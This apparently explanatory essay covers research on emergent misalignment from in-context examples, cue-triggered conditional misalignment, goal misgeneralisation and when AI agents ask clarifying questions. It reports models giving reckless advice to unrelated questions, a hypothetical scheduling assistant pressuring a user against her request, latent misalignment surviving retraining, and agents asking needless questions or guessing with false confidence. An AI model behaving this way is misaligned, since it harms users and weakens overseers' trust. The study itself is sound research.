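Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), Afonin and colleagues reported that demonstrations in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the model's weights.

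In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect depends on the way the prompt presents the examples. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, most of them about other topics. The same advice appeared as an assistant's earlier responses in one version of the prompt and as excerpts from documents in another.

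Presenting the advice as responses raised the share of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports, compared with under 1% for documents. The effect appeared for all ten sets of examples in each domain. It also appeared on the 35 questions furthest from topics such as money, physical risk and medicine, where 28.6% of answers were misaligned after the financial advice and 31.4% after the sports advice. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, for instance, the model recommended cutting off the user's existing social support.

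The latent-task account fits these results fairly well. Eight reckless answers about money could come from an assistant that is reckless about money or from one that is reckless about everything. Because all eight demonstrations concern money, they cannot distinguish the two, and the choice depends on the prior. A single reckless persona is a simple explanation of all eight answers, and it also implies a reckless answer to the question about loneliness. Quoted documents, by contrast, give evidence about their authors rather than about how the assistant should respond.

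Other results are consistent with this reading. Telling Gemini to continue the style and decision rule of the text raised the rate for the financial documents from 0% to 68.0%. The same instruction had no effect when the documents contained safe advice. A description of the reckless behavior could also replace the examples.

None of this establishes that the model infers a persona. Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would also produce their results. The broad answers may not even be a misreading of the prompt, since someone who writes eight reckless responses and leaves space for a ninth may well want another reckless one.

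The effect also varied greatly between models. With financial advice, it was 10.9 points in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Training must account for these differences, because all the models were given the same demonstrations. Even in Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight financial examples and weakened in longer prompts as refusals became more common. If each example only added evidence for a reckless persona, the effect should have kept growing.

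### Comparison with goals fixed by training

Inferring a task from a prompt and acquiring a goal in training can go wrong for the same reason. The evidence fits several rules, and something else determines which one the model infers or learns. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had shown whether color or shape mattered.

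The remedy is similar too. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Those levels helped because, as with the sentence about the hiker in the meadow, the two rules give different results there.

However, if a model asks "What's 6?", the user can reply that it should only ask about letters, and the model can take this into account in its next answer. An instruction can also prevent the problem. When Liu and colleagues prompted Gemini to continue the reckless advice, 40.0% to 56.2% of its answers were misaligned. When a system message, which takes priority over the user's text, marked the advice as untrusted evidence, Gemini gave no misaligned answers out of 105 in any of the four conditions.

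The agent that followed its partner around the spheres shows how a trained goal can persist. It could observe the penalties it received, which gave it enough information to stop following and look for the right order. But it kept following, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. Shah and colleagues also imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that has learned to book restaurants. When Alice asks for a video call, it tries to persuade her to go out instead. A model that has merely misread a prompt, and has no further aim that the correction would frustrate, does not behave this way.

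Retraining may only partly remove a behavior that seems to be gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines interventions after which emergent misalignment shows up only when the prompt contains a particular cue. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on bad security advice framed as educational. When the cue was present, the resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 29.8% of the time if another model had written the training responses, but never if GPT-4.1 had written them.

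It is also uncertain whether prompts and training produce broad misalignment in the same way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the misalignment produced by training to features that represent a persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) supports this with experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model. Removing a small set of directions from the model's activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding those directions to the model as it was before this training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so it didn't specifically block the spread from narrow behavior to broad misalignment.

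Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the persona explanation. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the training data. After training, models gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models prompted to adopt an evil persona showed no such trend, which suggests that the trained models had not switched to a new character that was equally harmful on every question. However, Li and colleagues compared training with explicit persona prompts, so their result doesn't show whether a handful of demonstrations acts more like training or more like a persona prompt.

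Gopher's redundant questions are weak evidence that powerful systems will acquire dangerous goals. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found the known examples of goal misgeneralisation sparse, open to interpretation and not harmful in themselves. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so we can infer little from those examples about how often it occurs. They list an instruction-tuned model that gave advice on shoplifting as only a possible example, because the people who rated its training answers may have preferred that sort of helpfulness.

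Correcting a prompt is easy, but it also has limits. Someone has to notice the mistake, and a wrongly sorted film review is much harder to spot than the question "What's 6?" An unattended agent may take many steps before anyone looks. A correction also lasts only while it stays in the context, whereas the prior that caused the mistake is in the weights and will affect the next conversation with the same prompt. Changing that prior requires further training, such as the fine-tuning on ambiguous prompts that helped GPT-3 in the AmbiBench experiments.

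## Guessing, hedging or asking the user

Someone has to notice that a model has misread a prompt before they can correct it. The model can often avoid the mistake by asking what the user meant before it acts, but questions take up the user's time. Deciding whether to ask means weighing that time against the harm of a wrong guess, using the posterior over tasks to estimate how likely a wrong guess is.

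### The cost of each option

Suppose a user gives a model the sentences about the duck in the canyon (labeled X) and the researcher in the museum (labeled Y) and asks it to label a thousand more. Possible rules include X for outdoor places, X for animals and X for sentences under thirty characters. The model assigns these posterior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

The model can guess by following the most probable rule. It can hedge by producing an answer that serves several tasks, such as one column of labels by place and another by subject. Or it can ask the user for the rule. Suppose we assign a penalty of 10 to labeling the batch by the wrong rule, 1 to asking a question, and 2 to making the user choose between two columns.

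| Option | If the outdoor rule is right | If the animal rule is right | If the length rule is right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess: label by place | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Hedge: label by place and by subject | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Ask for the rule, then label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Asking is the cheapest option here. In general, if the leading task has probability p, a mistake costs L and a question costs c, guessing costs (1 − p) × L on average. A question that settles the task is cheaper than guessing when

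1 − p > c ÷ L

With these numbers, the break-even chance of error is 10%. If the penalty for a mistake were 1,000, as it might be if the task involved deleting files, a 0.1% chance of error would justify a question. If the user were away and the delay made the penalty for asking 5, hedging would be best.

Whether a model should ask depends on the chance of a wrong output, so it has no reason to ask which rule the user means if the candidate rules give the same labels for all thousand sentences. The Bayes-optimal predictor hedges by averaging its predictions over the possible tasks. This works when the output is a probability, but an agent that has to book a flight must choose one task.

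### Choosing the question

Users can't always state their rule, but they can usually label another sentence. Some sentences separate the remaining rules better than others, and a common way to compare them is by the expected information from asking about each one. This is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits and equals −Σ p × log₂ p. In the example, it starts at 1.16 bits.

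| Sentence for the user to label | Outdoor rule (0.7) | Animal rule (0.2) | Length rule (0.1) | Expected information | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The duck is in the canyon | X | X | X | 0 bits | 2.3 |
| The hiker is in the museum | Y | Y | X | 0.47 bits | 1.9 |
| The hiker is in the meadow | X | Y | X | 0.72 bits | 1.8 |
| The researcher is in the meadow | X | Y | Y | 0.88 bits | 1.3 |

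The last column assumes that the user labels correctly and that the model keeps asking as long as the chance of error is above 10%. With probability 0.7, the user labels the researcher in the meadow X, and only the outdoor rule is left. If the label is Y, the animal rule is only twice as likely as the length rule, so the model asks a second question. On average, the model asks 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 questions. If it asks about the hiker in the meadow first, it needs a second question 80% of the time.

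Ranking questions by how much information they provide can give a different order from ranking them by the chance of error they leave. If the model could ask only once, asking about the hiker in the meadow would be as good as asking about the researcher in the meadow, because either question leaves a 10% chance of following the wrong rule. An open question such as "What decides the label?" would provide all 1.16 bits at once, if the user could answer it.

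### GPT-4 as an interviewer

Li and colleagues, who gave the tennis articles example, tested all these kinds of question in 2023 with 388 participants. They describe the aim as minimising a weighted sum of how much time and effort the user spends and how much the model's choices differ from the user's. GPT-4 had five minutes to find out a person's views on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. It asked the person to label examples it had made up, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. Other participants wrote a prompt describing their preferences or labelled existing articles.

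GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases and was scored on the probability it gave to the right answer. Its questions led to better predictions than people's own prompts in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions on all three topics, although there were too few participants to confirm the difference for stealing bread. People generally found answering questions at least as easy as writing a prompt, and often easier.

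For email addresses, people's written prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information. The difference may be due to chance, but some participants had also misdescribed their preferences. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". A concrete example can bring out a preference that the user forgot or never had to think about.

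### Agents with details missing

In these interviews, GPT-4 had instructions to ask questions, but an agent in the middle of a long task has to decide for itself whether to interrupt the user. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 285 incomplete requests built from three existing collections of agent tasks. A language model split each complete request into details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context, then removed one or two. For example, a request to calculate each employee's earnings from attendance data and salary rates no longer mentioned calculating earnings.

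The researchers then ran agents on the incomplete requests to see which details mattered. They call a missing detail outcome-critical if the agents always failed without it, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably worked it out. In the main experiment, agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original request and answered only questions about the missing details.

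The table gives the results for 100 requests that required various software tools. A request counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
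| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Three models have perfect scores on the complete requests because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that those three had solved. Scores still dropped a lot when the requests were incomplete and the models asked no questions. Asking questions recovered more than half of that drop for most models.

When models repaired code from incomplete requests, asking questions mattered more than guessing well. Without questions, Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the requests and GPT-5.2 solved 69%. When the models could ask questions, Sonnet asked in only 11% of attempts and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and rose to 91%.

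GPT-5.2 also asked many questions it didn't need. In the tasks with software tools, it asked questions in 97% of attempts, although a fifth of the missing details were benign. By Pu and colleagues' measure, Sonnet 4.5 solved one additional request for about every six questions, and GPT-5.2 one for about every fourteen. If a failure is as bad as ten questions, as in the labeling example, only Sonnet's questions were worth asking on average.

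Models can ask fewer questions when the prompt describes a user whose time is limited. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when its instructions described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive. Its average progress on the tasks improved by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. The questions it dropped were therefore less useful than the ones it kept, but they still would have helped.

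Making a detail vague can do more harm than deleting it. One version of a spreadsheet task replaced an exact color code with "a specific shade of blue". In a test on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 19.2% of the time when details were made vague and 29.6% when they were deleted. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice that a detail is missing but make a confident assumption about a vague phrase such as "the file".

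LHAW leaves out requests that still look complete after a detail is removed. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" loses the ages, it becomes a valid request for all users. Pu and colleagues filtered out such cases because an agent that carries out the new task has done nothing wrong. But a real user can forget to mention an age range, and then nothing in the request prompts the agent to ask. Demonstrations that fit a familiar task and an unusual one equally well don't prompt a question either, so LHAW is probably a better test of how agents handle visible gaps than of how they handle this kind of ambiguity.

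### Noticing that something is missing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether agents notice missing information and whether they use the answers they get. They took 500 reports of software problems that contained enough information to fix them, and had GPT-4o write summaries that left out much of the detail. When required to ask questions, agents working from the summaries recovered between 54% and 89% of their performance with the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most.

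When asking questions was optional, most models could hardly distinguish a full report from a summary. The table shows how often some of them made each kind of mistake under instructions that encouraged questions to different degrees.

| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked about a full report | Failed to ask about a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
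| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 0% | 100% |

Strong encouragement made Sonnet 4 better at both. Llama asked almost every time, much as Gopher asked about expressions with no unknowns. Qwen never asked, but poor coding skill doesn't explain this, since it does about as well as Sonnet 4 when the reports are complete.

A model may also know that something is missing and still ask the wrong question. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested this in *QuestBench* with problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact. They distinguish such problems from ambiguous ones, in which each interpretation has its own answer. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, for instance, the number left is unknown under any interpretation. The model had to choose the right question from a list. OpenAI's o1-preview did so for 91% of school math word problems,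 but for only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems.

Models did poorly on logic even when they could solve the underlying puzzles. Accuracy barely changed when Li, Kim and Wang counted only puzzles that a model could solve with the missing fact restored. In a separate test that let models answer "not sure", about 42% of the planning problems lacked a necessary fact, but GPT-4o gave this answer 0.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.6%.

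### Finding the task through conversation

Those models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble when the request is vague from the start. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden, in this case the task. At each turn, the language model sees the conversation so far and either continues it or starts work.

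A simulated user might begin with "I need something to keep him busy" when the actual task was to buy a toy excavator. After each turn, in a separate conversation, each model ranked 15 candidate tasks by how well they fitted. When the models decided to start work, the right task was at the top of their list 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional assignments and 32% for computer tasks. Random guessing would put it there 7% of the time. GPT-5.4 started after an average of one to two and a half turns in all three settings.

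Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant for five shopping tasks with more specific opening requests. People identified the right product 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for a typical one. With so few tasks, people's lead over the best model could be due to chance. But when the models read the conversations that people had conducted, their median accuracy rose to 49.5%, so they could draw the right conclusion from good answers but had trouble getting those answers themselves.

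This conclusion applies to models that answer without much reasoning, because Dai and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible. In other experiments, reasoning strongly affected how well models calculated a posterior, and it might also help them choose questions.

### Training models to ask

Developers can train this skill if they start from complete requests. They hide some details from the model, let it question a simulated user who knows them, and reward questions that help. Three recent methods measure that help in different ways:

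- *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards a set of questions according to how much of the lost usefulness the answers restore.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) treats each exchange as a Bayesian update and rewards the shift in the model's probability toward the user's true goal.
- Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure how much the user's reply raises the log-likelihood of the right answer under a fixed copy of the model.

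Under the last method, a question gets a reward of ln 4, or about 1.4, if the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, and zero if the reply changes nothing. This reward teaches the model how to ask but not when, so the method adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. Li, Wu and Meng found that prompting alone wasn't enough, because models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that missed the necessary detail.

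Unlike the expected information in the labeling example, these rewards use the true task, which is available to the training program but not to the model. A sensible question can therefore earn a poor reward when the user's answer happens to be misleading, but over many conversations the average reward should favor questions that distinguish between the tasks.

Dai and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on shopping tasks, rewarding it for ranking the right product highly, with a small penalty for each turn. Its accuracy rose from 15.2% to 23.6%. The share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%, while the share in which it was uncertain and wrong rose from 32.0% to 57.5%. The training did more to reduce false confidence than to make the model ask questions. The model still started work while uncertain, and its conversations became slightly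 shorter, as the penalty for each turn would encourage.

### Costs and limits of asking

Even a model that rarely asks questions about clear requests can annoy its users if most requests are clear. Half the reports in the Ambig-SWE test lacked details. Suppose only 5% of real requests lack them, and a model has the error rates of Claude Sonnet 4 when strongly encouraged to ask. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask for clarification on about 41 of the 50 incomplete ones and about 29 of the 950 complete ones, so roughly four in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. With the error rates of Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the table, more than eight in ten would be.

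An agent can ask fewer questions by looking for the answers itself first. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately and averaged six. Sonnet 4 explored the code first, then averaged four and learned almost as much from the answers.

Comparing the penalties for guessing and asking also relies on the model's own estimate of its chance of error. If the true chance is 30% but the model puts it at 5%, it guesses, with an average penalty of 3, when asking would have had a penalty of 1. If the true chance is 5% but the model puts it at 30%, it asks, with a penalty of 1, when guessing would have averaged 0.5. Overconfidence is therefore the worse fault when mistakes carry a large penalty, and models showed it when they almost never answered "not sure". Larger models don't necessarily avoid it. Within the Qwen3.5 family, Dai and colleagues found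 that the largest model ranked the right task higher than the smallest one did, but was also confident and wrong on more of the computer tasks (17.9% compared with 4.8%).

A user may not know the answer. DeepSeek's model in the Ambig-SWE experiments often asked about details of the code that someone reporting a problem couldn't be expected to know. In the labeling example, if the user can answer with probability a and the model otherwise has to guess, the expected loss from asking is 1 + (1 − a) × 3, which is less than the 3 for guessing as long as a is above one third. A wrong answer does more harm than no answer, because the model then follows it with confidence. Asking is worthwhile only if fewer than 20% of the answers are wrong.

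Users like the one who misdescribed their own rule for email addresses may answer better when asked about a concrete example than when asked an abstract question. If a user hasn't decided what they want, the model has no task to infer yet. A rough draft or a few alternatives may be more useful than another question, because the user can form a preference by looking at them.

Nearly all the experiments on agents used simulated users who had the complete request and answered patiently. Dai and colleagues compared their simulated user with real people and got similar results (42.0% and 40.9% accuracy), but those people were describing tasks they had already completed. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about users who are impatient, inconsistent or undecided.

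### What developers tell their models to do

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these leave much of the decision to the model. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection describes how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. In Bayesian terms, these sources can sharpen the posterior without the model having to ask the user.

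An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the model should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is close to the rule of weighing the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking, since it directs questions to where a wrong assumption would matter, but it sets no threshold for asking.

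Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) likewise generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any necessary rules itself and to find the best action in cases the rules don't cover. A fixed threshold for asking would be hard to write because the burden of a question and the harm from a mistake vary so much between requests. But a policy based on judgment works only as well as the model's judgment, and in the experiments, models with similar abilities differed widely in when they asked.

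Worked examples could make such a policy more definite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. The main criticism was that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so these examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a difficult case.
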